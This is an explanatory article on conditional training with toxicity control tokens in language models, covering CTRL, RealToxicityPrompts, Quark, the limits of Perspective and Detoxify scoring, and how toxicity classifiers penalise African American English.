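# Toxicity control tokens and conditional training in language models

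## What toxicity labels and conditional training are

Toxicity control tokens are labels that developers insert into the training text of a language model to mark which passages are toxic. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If "good" stood before every harmless sentence in the training text and "bad" before every insulting one, a developer could start the model's output with "good", and the model would mostly continue with the kind of text that followed that label in training. Researchers call this method conditional training. The simplest alternative for keeping abuse out of a model's output is to delete abusive text before training, whereas conditional training keeps that text so that the model can still learn from it.

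Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The definition concerns tone and its effect on other people in the conversation, so false medical advice and politely worded instructions for building a weapon are not toxic in this sense.

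### Why a model that imitates web text writes insults

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a document $x$ with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, training maximises

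$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_j \log \pi(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is kind or cruel. An insult in the training data counts exactly as much as a recipe of the same length, so a model that predicts web text well has to give insults roughly the probability that they have on the web.

That probability is low but well above zero. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured it in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in an open copy of that data. Each collection held about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. An automatic classifier rated 2.1% of the documents in the copy as toxic and 4.3% of those in the original, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from the original. When GPT-2 wrote without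 a prompt, the most toxic of 100 short outputs had an expected toxicity score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How a toxicity classifier scores text

Eight million documents are too many for people to label by hand, so the labels come from a toxicity classifier, a second and usually much smaller model that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Its developers ask people to rate comments against a definition of toxicity, then train the classifier to predict those ratings. Conversation AI, the research initiative whose models Perspective API serves, describes the score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

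Perspective API is the best-known of these classifiers. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free online service that newspapers, researchers and others can use to score short texts. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners and almost two billion requests a day. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues described the model behind the service as a convolutional network, a fairly simple kind of neural network, that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor. That model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, half of it from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages and half from multilingual web pages. It then learned to predict human toxicity ratings from 38 million labelled records,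 which were heavily skewed towards English.

Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests after February.

Detoxify, the other classifier that researchers use most, is open software from Unitary, a content-moderation company, so anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* traces its several versions to three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. The "original" version was trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which 5,000 crowd-workers had rated, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. The "unbiased" version was trained on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Its name refers to the second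 competition's aim of reducing bias in how classifiers score comments that mention particular identity groups, and does not mean that Unitary had removed all bias. Unitary also offers a multilingual version.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes reading Perspective's scores as the probability that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues had read them in roughly that way because Jigsaw had calibrated them. But Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic, unlike any ordinary collection of text. In a half-toxic set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 3 texts in 100 are toxic and nothing else changes, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 3/97, a probability of about 22%. The objection seems right, so a threshold of 0.5 is better understood as a convention than as the point where a text becomes more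 likely toxic than not.

The ratings behind the scores also follow a looser standard than Jigsaw's public definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions to raters require only one of these. Raters also disagree with one another. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that, for content that Perspective scored as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the study's participants agreed.

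Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their own judgments. Three of them judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their judgments and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which is what researchers use it to score when they evaluate a language model. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity and text in African American English.

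### Conditional training and Bayes' rule

Let $x$ be a piece of text and $c$ its label. Conditional training puts $c$ in front of $x$ and runs ordinary next-token training on the pair. The quantity that training maximises splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(c, x) = \log \pi(c) + \log \pi(x \mid c)$$

The first part teaches the model how often each label occurs. The second teaches it which text follows which label, which is what a developer relies on when using the model. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the method sentence by sentence, putting a "good" or "bad" label before each one. A sentence was labeled "good" if its Detoxify score was low enough and "bad" otherwise. To generate text with the trained model, they placed "good" at the start and sampled from $p(x \mid c = \text{good})$.

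Bayes' rule shows what this distribution contains. Write $p(x)$ for the frequency of a text in the unlabelled training data, and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier labels that text good. Then

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

The denominator is the share of all text labelled "good". It is the same for every $x$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. A model that has learned its labelled data perfectly therefore samples from the original distribution of web text, with each text weighted by the probability that the classifier labels it "good". The classifier is the only source of information about toxicity in the formula. If it gives a veiled insult and a harmless remark the same label, the model produces them in the same proportion to each other as in the original distribution.

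With a single cut-off score, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is either 1 or 0, so the formula gives the distribution of the texts that passed. A model trained on only those texts would, in the ideal case, write from the same distribution. The case for labels over deletion therefore depends on how real models learn. A model with limited data may learn grammar, facts and an understanding of hostile language from the "bad" text, and all of this may help it even when it writes after "good". But real models also learn imperfectly, so some text like the "bad" examples can leak into what they write after "good".

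### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a classifier labels 1,000 sentences, 100 of which are insults. It correctly flags 90 of the insults and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 sentences.

| | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Other sentences | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Insults made up 10% of the original text, but they make up only 1.2% of the sentences labelled "good" (10 of 865). A model that has learned the labels perfectly will write insults at that lower rate after "good". This is a large improvement, but all of it comes from removing the 90 insults that the classifier recognised. The ten it missed have become slightly more common, rising from 1.0% of the text to 1.2%, because they now belong to a smaller total. Anything the classifier fails to recognise, such as sarcasm or coded slurs, is labelled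 "good".

The 45 harmless sentences mislabeled as toxic made up 4.5% of the original text, and the model will not write them after "good". Losing a random sample of that size would go unnoticed, but if most of the sentences share a dialect or mention a particular group of people, the model learns that such language does not belong in good text.

Insults are rarer in real training data than in this example, so a larger share of the sentences labelled bad are harmless. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 sentences are insults, close to the rate that Gehman and colleagues found in the open copy of GPT-2's data, and that the classifier's error rates stay the same. The classifier catches 18 insults and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 other sentences. Only 2 of the 933 sentences labelled good are then insults (0.2%), but 49 of the 67 labelled bad, almost three quarters, are harmless. A developer can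 raise the cut-off score to flag fewer harmless sentences, but more insults will then be labelled good.

Hostile prompts, by contrast, raise the share of insults among the continuations labeled good. A model usually continues text that somebody else has started, and after a hostile opening most of the likely continuations are hostile. If 80 of 100 continuations were insults, the same classifier would miss 8 of them and pass 19 of the 20 harmless ones, so insults would make up 8 of the 27 continuations labeled good, or about 30%. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but far more of the text it labels is hostile. A model can therefore look safe when it writes freely and still produce plenty of abuse after a hostile prompt, so researchers test it with prompts.

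### Filtering, fine-tuning and steering

Conditional training has three main alternatives, and later experiments compare it with all of them. Filtering removes text that scores above a toxicity threshold before training. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on unfiltered web text and trains it further on selected text or on human judgments of its output. Steering during decoding changes how the model picks each next token without changing its weights, for instance by setting the probability of listed swear words to zero.

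Conditional training requires a score for every segment of the training data, but adds little more than a label to the text when the model is used. Some other forms of steering require much more computation every time the model generates text. For example, PPLM, which Gehman and colleagues tested, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation. It took 14 seconds per output, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

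### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Most of this literature tests models on RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built in 2020. They scored sentences from the open copy of GPT-2's training data with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Without this even sampling, nearly all of the sentences would have been harmless. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, which gave them about 100,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. Some of the others end in a way that could easily lead to a toxic continuation, such as with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

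To test a model, a researcher has it write 25 continuations of each prompt and scores each continuation with Perspective. In the original study, continuations were up to 20 tokens long. Two numbers summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

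If the most toxic continuations of two prompts score 0.8 and 0.3, expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.55. Toxicity probability is 50%, because one of the two prompts has a continuation above the toxicity threshold. Papers usually give both metrics because a detoxification method can change one without changing the other. Lowering the 0.8 to 0.6, for example, would reduce expected maximum toxicity to 0.45 but leave toxicity probability at 50%.

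GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on the toxic prompts and 0.51 on the others, with toxicity probabilities of 88% and 48%. GPT-3, a far larger model, had nearly the same results. Both metrics describe the worst of many attempts, which suits a product that answers millions of people but makes the numbers look alarming next to a simple average. The 48% figure means that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of only 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure. Because prompts differ in risk, the true average rate is somewhat higher.

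A more serious problem arises when the same classifier labels the training text and grades the model's output. In the first worked example, 865 of the sentences labelled good (1.2%) were insults. If a model reproduced those insults, the same classifier would grade them as non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and find it in much of the field's work with Perspective. Labelling with Detoxify and grading with Perspective is better, but the two are not independent, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

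Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without letting researchers request an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net drop of 49% in toxic prompts. A newer method may therefore appear to beat an older one partly because a later version of Perspective gave its outputs lower scores, unless the researchers scored both sets of outputs at the same time. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will preserve a baseline after the service closes. Those scores do not cover text that future models write, so from January 2027 new results on RealToxicityPrompts will need a different classifier.

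## The first control codes and toxicity tokens, 2019 to 2022

Researchers first used conditional training in large language models to control what kind of text a model writes, without focusing on toxicity in particular. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) described a Salesforce model of the same name, trained on text that always followed a label. The model had 1.63 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and its developers called it the largest language model publicly released at the time. Later tests of toxicity tokens used GPT-2 and models of similar age, so their scores are weak evidence of how toxic current models are.

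### CTRL's control codes

Keskar and colleagues labeled each text by its source, so they needed neither a classifier nor human raters. They called these labels control codes. English Wikipedia articles had the code "Wikipedia", Project Gutenberg books had "Books", Amazon reviews had "Reviews", and general web pages had "Links". Posts from several dozen Reddit communities had codes such as "Horror", "Legal" and "Politics". Some codes took a second, more specific code, such as a star rating after "Reviews" or a web address after "Links".

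Keskar and colleagues treated 140 GB of training text as one long stream and cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens. They put the source's code at the start of every sequence, so even a passage from the middle of a novel followed the code "Books". The narrower codes appeared only at certain points in the stream, often at the start of a document. Training maximised $\log p(x \mid c)$, the log-probability of the text $x$ given its code $c$.

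CTRL users could get different text from the same opening words by changing the code. After "Horror", the words "A knife" led to a scene with screaming and a spider, and after "Reviews" they led to a satisfied customer's four-star review. Invented web addresses also worked as codes. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May if it contained 2018. Other codes made the model translate or answer questions.

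CTRL users could choose only among distinctions that its developers had labelled. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which introduced the steering method PPLM, compared it with CTRL on seven topics and found matching CTRL codes for all but two, military and space. CTRL also had no code for toxicity, so users who wanted civil text could at best choose a source whose text tended to be civil.

Gehman and colleagues' results show that this achieved little. When CTRL wrote without a prompt, the Wikipedia code made its output clearly less toxic than that of the other models they tested. With non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, however, its toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) was 44% after the Wikipedia code and 50% after the "Links" code. With toxic prompts, the figures were 82% and 85%. The model seems to have followed the prompt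 more than the code, since Wikipedia contains few insults but also few articles that begin like a hostile Reddit comment.

Keskar and colleagues also used CTRL's codes to rank possible sources for a given text, by computing how probable the text was after each code. For a complaint about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the top source was a legal-advice community. Small changes to the text could change the ranking. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." moved a forum for simple explanations to first place and dropped a conspiracy forum from the top three. Keskar and colleagues warned that the ranking reflects correlations in the training data and does not measure truth.

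### Toxicity tokens on GPT-2

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues ran what appears to be the first test of control tokens for toxicity, adapting CTRL's method to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They took a random sample of about 150,000 documents from the open copy of GPT-2's training data and put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token before each one. They then continued GPT-2's pretraining with three passes through the labelled sample. To test the result, they put the "nontoxic" token before every prompt.

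They compared the tokens with four other methods:

- **Further pretraining on non-toxic text** used the same number of documents and passes, without labels, but took only the 2% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.
- **Vocabulary shifting** learned how strongly each token in the vocabulary goes with toxic or non-toxic text, then raised the odds of the non-toxic ones during generation.
- **The word filter** banned listed slurs and swear words.
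- **PPLM** steered generation with a toxicity classifier.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| Toxicity tokens | 0.73 | 0.49 | 84% | 44% |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 59% | 23% |
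| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 80% | 39% |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 81% | 43% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 49% | 17% |

The tokens did slightly worse than a list of banned words on every measure. They helped most when the model wrote without a prompt, where the probability of toxicity fell from 33% to 26%. Further pretraining on non-toxic text brought that figure down to 9%.

PPLM's lead in the table may partly reflect its smaller sample. Because the method was slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and the worst of 10 is usually milder than the worst of 25. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 17% in 10 continuations would become about 37% in 25, well above the 23% for further pretraining. Prompts differ in risk, so the true rise would be smaller, but it could still put PPLM behind further pretraining.

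None of the methods that Gehman and colleagues checked made GPT-2 much worse at predicting ordinary web text. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It rose from 18.0 to 18.9 with the tokens and to 18.6 after further pretraining on non-toxic text. However, the tokens reduced toxicity very little.

### Why the tokens did so little

The short extra training phase can't fully explain the tokens' limited effect. The model had to learn the meaning of two new tokens from a sample with less than 2% as many documents as GPT-2's original training data, but further pretraining on non-toxic text used just as many documents and cut toxicity far more. A phase of this length was also enough to make GPT-2 much more toxic. When Gehman and colleagues trained a copy on the most toxic 2% of documents, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 48%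 to 77%.

The mix of labels was probably a larger problem. Only 2.1% of documents in the open copy reach a toxicity score of 0.5. If Gehman and colleagues used that score as the cutoff between their two tokens, they labelled about 3,000 of the 150,000 documents toxic and the rest "nontoxic". By Bayes' rule, a model that learned these labels perfectly would write each document in the "nontoxic" group only 1.02 times as often with the "nontoxic" token as without it (1/0.979), so its output after that token would be almost the same as ordinary web text.

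The documents for further pretraining, by contrast, had an average toxicity score of 0.021, and none scored above 0.032. The table therefore compares labelling with a loose cut-off to removal with an extremely strict one, so its results reflect both differences. Adding tokens to an equal mix of the least and most toxic documents would have been a fairer test. Gehman and colleagues had such a mix but used it for vocabulary shifting.

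Labelling whole documents made the signal even less precise. A long news report that quotes one insult may well have a low score overall, so the model sees the insult in a document marked "nontoxic". The model was then tested on much shorter text, a continuation of up to 20 tokens after half a sentence. At about the same time, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) labelled smaller segments in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. For a Facebook chatbot, they had a classifier judge each reply in the training conversations and added a "safe" or "unsafe" token to the conversation before it, so the label described exactly the text that the model had to write next. During use the token was always "safe".

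GPT-2 had also learned to follow one insult with another long before it was trained with labels, and the new token had to counteract that training. Gehman and colleagues suggested that models may memorise toxic text or find it especially hard to unlearn. Their best evidence is that GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts after three passes over the cleanest 2% of documents. They ran no experiment to separate this cause from the others, which would require, among other things, a model trained with labels throughout pretraining. CTRL was trained with its codes from the start, and its Wikipedia code still did little to counteract a prompt, but that code marked a source and not a level of toxicity.

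### Quark: labelling the model's own output

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, got far larger reductions from control tokens by labelling text that the model itself had written. Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, starts from a pretrained model, and for toxicity Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 large. It needs a set of prompts, here 85,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and a reward, which is a number that says how good an output is. The reward was Perspective's toxicity score turned upside down, so that 1 meant non-toxic. The procedure then runs as follows:

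1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt.
2. Perspective scores each continuation, and the results go into a pool.
3. The program sorts the pool by reward and divides it into five bands of equal size.
4. Each band gets its own control token, which goes in front of the prompt.
5. The model trains on examples from all five bands, each with its token.
6. The model writes new continuations with the best band's token in front of the prompt. These join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

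Lu and colleagues had the model generate new text in 16 rounds over 8,000 training updates. After training, a user always puts the best band's token before the prompt.

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and the token $r_k$ of its band, step 5 maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second is a penalty that grows as the new model's next-token probabilities, $p_\theta$, move away from those of the original model, $p_0$. It helps keep the writing from getting worse as the model's output becomes more polite. The weight $\beta$ was 0.05.

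Because the bands are relative, a continuation in the best band can drop to a lower one as the model improves and better continuations join the pool. Suppose the model learns every band perfectly, there is no penalty, and each round adds as many continuations as the pool held at the start. The best band starts as the least toxic 20% of the original model's output, then narrows to the equivalent of the least toxic 6.7% after one round and 2.9% after two. Real training falls short of this, but the example shows how Quark can reduce toxicity much further than a single fixed cut-off that nearly all text passes. The five labels are also equally common, whereas Gehman and colleagues' "toxic" label was probably rare.

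Lu and colleagues tested Quark on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and compared it with earlier methods and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also trains a model to earn a high reward. Two of the earlier methods, GeDi and DExperts, use additional language models to steer the choice of each token. The last column gives the perplexity of the outputs under a larger GPT-2, a rough measure of fluency.

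| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unchanged | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark cut toxicity probability from 61.0% to 1.8% on prompts for short stories, a kind of text it had not been trained on. PPLM had almost no effect in this comparison, which used 25 continuations per prompt. The model and prompts differed from those used in 2020, but the result adds to the doubt about PPLM's earlier lead.

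### What changes when the text is the model's own

When a model trains on its own text, the labels apply to sentences it is likely to write, after the kind of prompt it will receive in use. Web documents instead contain other people's insults in other contexts. Further experiments by Lu and colleagues help separate the effect of training on the model's own text from the effect of repeating the process. When the original GPT-2 wrote all the continuations, so that the model never learned from its improved output, toxicity probability on their validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full procedure. Labelling the original model's output thus seems to achieve much of the reduction from about 52%, and most of the remainder comes from letting the improved model write the next batch.

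The tokens also mattered. A version without them, trained only on the best band, had a toxicity probability of 14.6%. When Lu and colleagues used the tokens to generate new continuations but still trained only on the best band, toxicity probability fell to 1.4%, lower than with full Quark. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and a measure of variety in the model's word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted to a narrow set of texts. In this small-scale comparison of filtering and labeling, removing the worse text made the output less toxic, but also less fluent and varied, than keeping it under a label.

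A prompt could still weaken the token's effect. Lu and colleagues also used Quark to steer sentiment and compared it with CTRL. After neutral prompts, 95% of Quark's continuations were positive, against 62% of CTRL's. After negative prompts, the figures fell to 47% and 19%. The toxicity test included no toxic prompts, so Lu and colleagues' 3.5% figure doesn't cover the toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, where Gehman and colleagues had found the highest rates.

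Training a model on its own output has drawbacks that these scores do not measure. The model gains no new knowledge. In the toxicity experiments, Lu and colleagues checked fluency and variety but not whether the model still did well at other tasks. Repeatedly selecting examples with one classifier also favours toxic text that the classifier misses. Lu and colleagues used Perspective both to choose Quark's training examples and to score its output, which makes the evaluation circular. They acknowledged that their models inherit Perspective's biases.

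Human raters also compared outputs. They found Quark's text less toxic than unchanged GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark tied with both PPO and further pretraining on non-toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, at 12% each, but beat both on the story prompts. Some of the gap between the human ratings and Perspective's scores is expected, because the raters saw randomly chosen outputs while the automatic metrics record the worst of 25. The ratings confirm that Quark made GPT-2 less toxic, but they are weaker evidence that it outperformed the closest competing methods.

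Quark's models also contain tokens that make them generate text from the most toxic band, and anyone with the model could use these to produce abuse. Lu and colleagues proposed deleting those tokens' entries from the model before release, which they expected to reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

The margins over older methods are also uncertain because Lu and colleagues scored Quark with the early 2022 version of Perspective but copied the scores of every baseline except PPO from a 2021 paper. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, another detoxification method, a few months after publication. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text was the same. A shift of that size would be enough to account for most of the gap between DExperts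 and Quark. It could not explain the drop from 18.3% to 3.5% in Lu and colleagues' own experiments, unless Perspective changed sharply while they were running them. PPO is the safest comparison because Lu and colleagues ran it themselves, but Quark's toxicity probability was less than one percentage point lower than PPO's, and they did not repeat the training runs to measure how much such figures vary by chance.

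## The harm done to minority dialects by toxicity filters, 2019 to 2021

Most of the methods described so far rely on a classifier to decide which text is toxic. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found that such classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless text in African American English (AAE), and that language models detoxified with them get worse at handling AAE and text about minority groups. These findings suggested that removing toxic text has significant drawbacks, although it had seemed to have almost none in the 2020 tests on GPT-2.

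Millions of people in the United States speak African American English (AAE), which has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. In "I be tripping", for example, "be" marks a habitual action. Many African Americans do not speak AAE, or speak it only in some settings, and some of its speakers are not African American. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as a harmless way of saying the first.

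### Inferring dialect from location and words

Tweets are not labelled by dialect, so most of this research depends on a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built from location data. They took 59.2 million geotagged tweets from 2013 and looked up the census block group each came from, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the racial make-up of these areas. The model then learned a vocabulary for each of four census groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian), on the assumption that the words people use tend to vary with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. It can assign different tweets by the same person to different vocabularies.

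Blodgett and colleagues checked the model's results against linguists' descriptions of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 fitted the Black-aligned vocabulary at least as well as the other vocabularies. Three well-known AAE grammatical constructions were roughly 9 to 14 times as common in tweets from Black-aligned users as in tweets from white-aligned users. The model therefore detects AAE on average, but it can be wrong about a single tweet. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that a tweet can get a high score because of its words or its author's neighbourhood.

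The words the model links to Black neighbourhoods also include respelled swear words. A tweet can therefore count as AAE partly because it contains swearing, and a toxicity classifier that reacts to swearing will then appear to react to dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) avoids this problem by rewriting standard English texts using nine documented grammatical features of AAE. This removes the need to guess a text's dialect, but the rewritten texts may not resemble what speakers actually write.

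### Dialect bias in labels and classifiers

Sap and colleagues applied the dialect model to two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowd-workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Tweets with a higher AAE score were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35).

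Classifiers trained on these collections wrongly flagged tweets in AAE more often than tweets in White-aligned English (WAE), the dialect model's equivalent category for white neighbourhoods. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of WAE tweets offensive. The classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of WAE tweets abusive. It also missed more WAE tweets that belonged in other categories, labelling 30.5% of them "none", compared with 4.2% for AAE.

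The 46.3% figure comes from an unusual set of tweets. The smaller collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate-speech database, so most of its tweets were offensive. The classifier got 94.3% of the AAE tweets right, so at most 12% of them (5.7/46.3) had a correct label other than "offensive." Some of those were probably hate speech, which had its own label.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on more ordinary tweets. The one trained on the smaller collection gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for WAE. Nobody had rated these tweets, so the comparison assumes that neither dialect is more toxic on average. A second test avoided inferring dialect by using tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The average was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. A smaller gap would be expected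 because the AAE score correlated only weakly (0.21) with stated race.

Swearing may explain some of these gaps, but no single word accounts for them. Sap and colleagues recomputed the correlations in the rated collections after removing every tweet that contained a particular word, and repeated this for many words. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was the "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they excluded tweets containing the form of the n-word that Black speakers use among themselves. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias against AAE in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections.

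In Sap and colleagues' tests, Perspective's scores also correlated with AAE, at 0.31 and 0.45 in the rated collections but only 0.06 in a broad sample of tweets. A correlation stays small when one group is rare, so comparing the groups' averages or rates is more informative. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective scored 27.9% of AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of WAE tweets. These measurements all predate the model Jigsaw described in 2022.

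### What raters did when they knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues next tested whether raters would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew the dialect. Three groups of crowd-workers rated 1,351 tweets from the two collections, and each group gave every tweet five ratings. The control group saw only the tweet, the second group also saw its inferred dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race.

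Raters in the control group judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. That share fell to 33.1% when raters saw the tweet's dialect and 30.1% when they saw the writer's likely race. The share of ratings in which raters were personally offended fell from 26.9% to 23.2% with dialect and 18.0% with race, but only the drop with race was statistically significant.

However, besides learning the dialect, these raters were also told in their instructions that certain words, including the n-word, are usually less toxic or harmless when Black speakers use them. Some raters may have followed this hint, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about an author's race can also feed raters' prejudices. The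 experiment shows that ratings of the same words change with what raters know, but judgments by AAE speakers would be a better test of which ratings are right.

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study by Sap and others, found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. The 2021 study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the judgments of raters with more racist beliefs.

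### How a classifier's bias enters a language model

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias to two features of the training data. Crowd-workers who don't know African American English (AAE) often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these comments learns to associate dialect words and identity terms with toxicity, so it gives higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contain them. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn and exaggerate a link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels.

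Filtering passes the bias on to the language model through the proportions of the remaining text. Let $a$ be a harmless sentence in AAE and $b$ its equivalent in WAE. By Bayes' rule, their relative frequency after filtering is

$$\frac{p(a \mid \text{kept})}{p(b \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(\text{kept} \mid a)}{p(\text{kept} \mid b)}$$

Sap and colleagues' abuse classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% of harmless African American English (AAE) and 4.5% of harmless White-aligned English (WAE). A filter with these error rates would keep 74.0% of harmless AAE and 95.5% of harmless WAE, reducing the frequency of harmless AAE relative to harmless WAE by almost a quarter (0.740/0.955 = 0.77). A model trained on the remaining text would underestimate how common AAE is. AAE was already scarce, making up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, the collection of web pages that Welbl and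 colleagues used.

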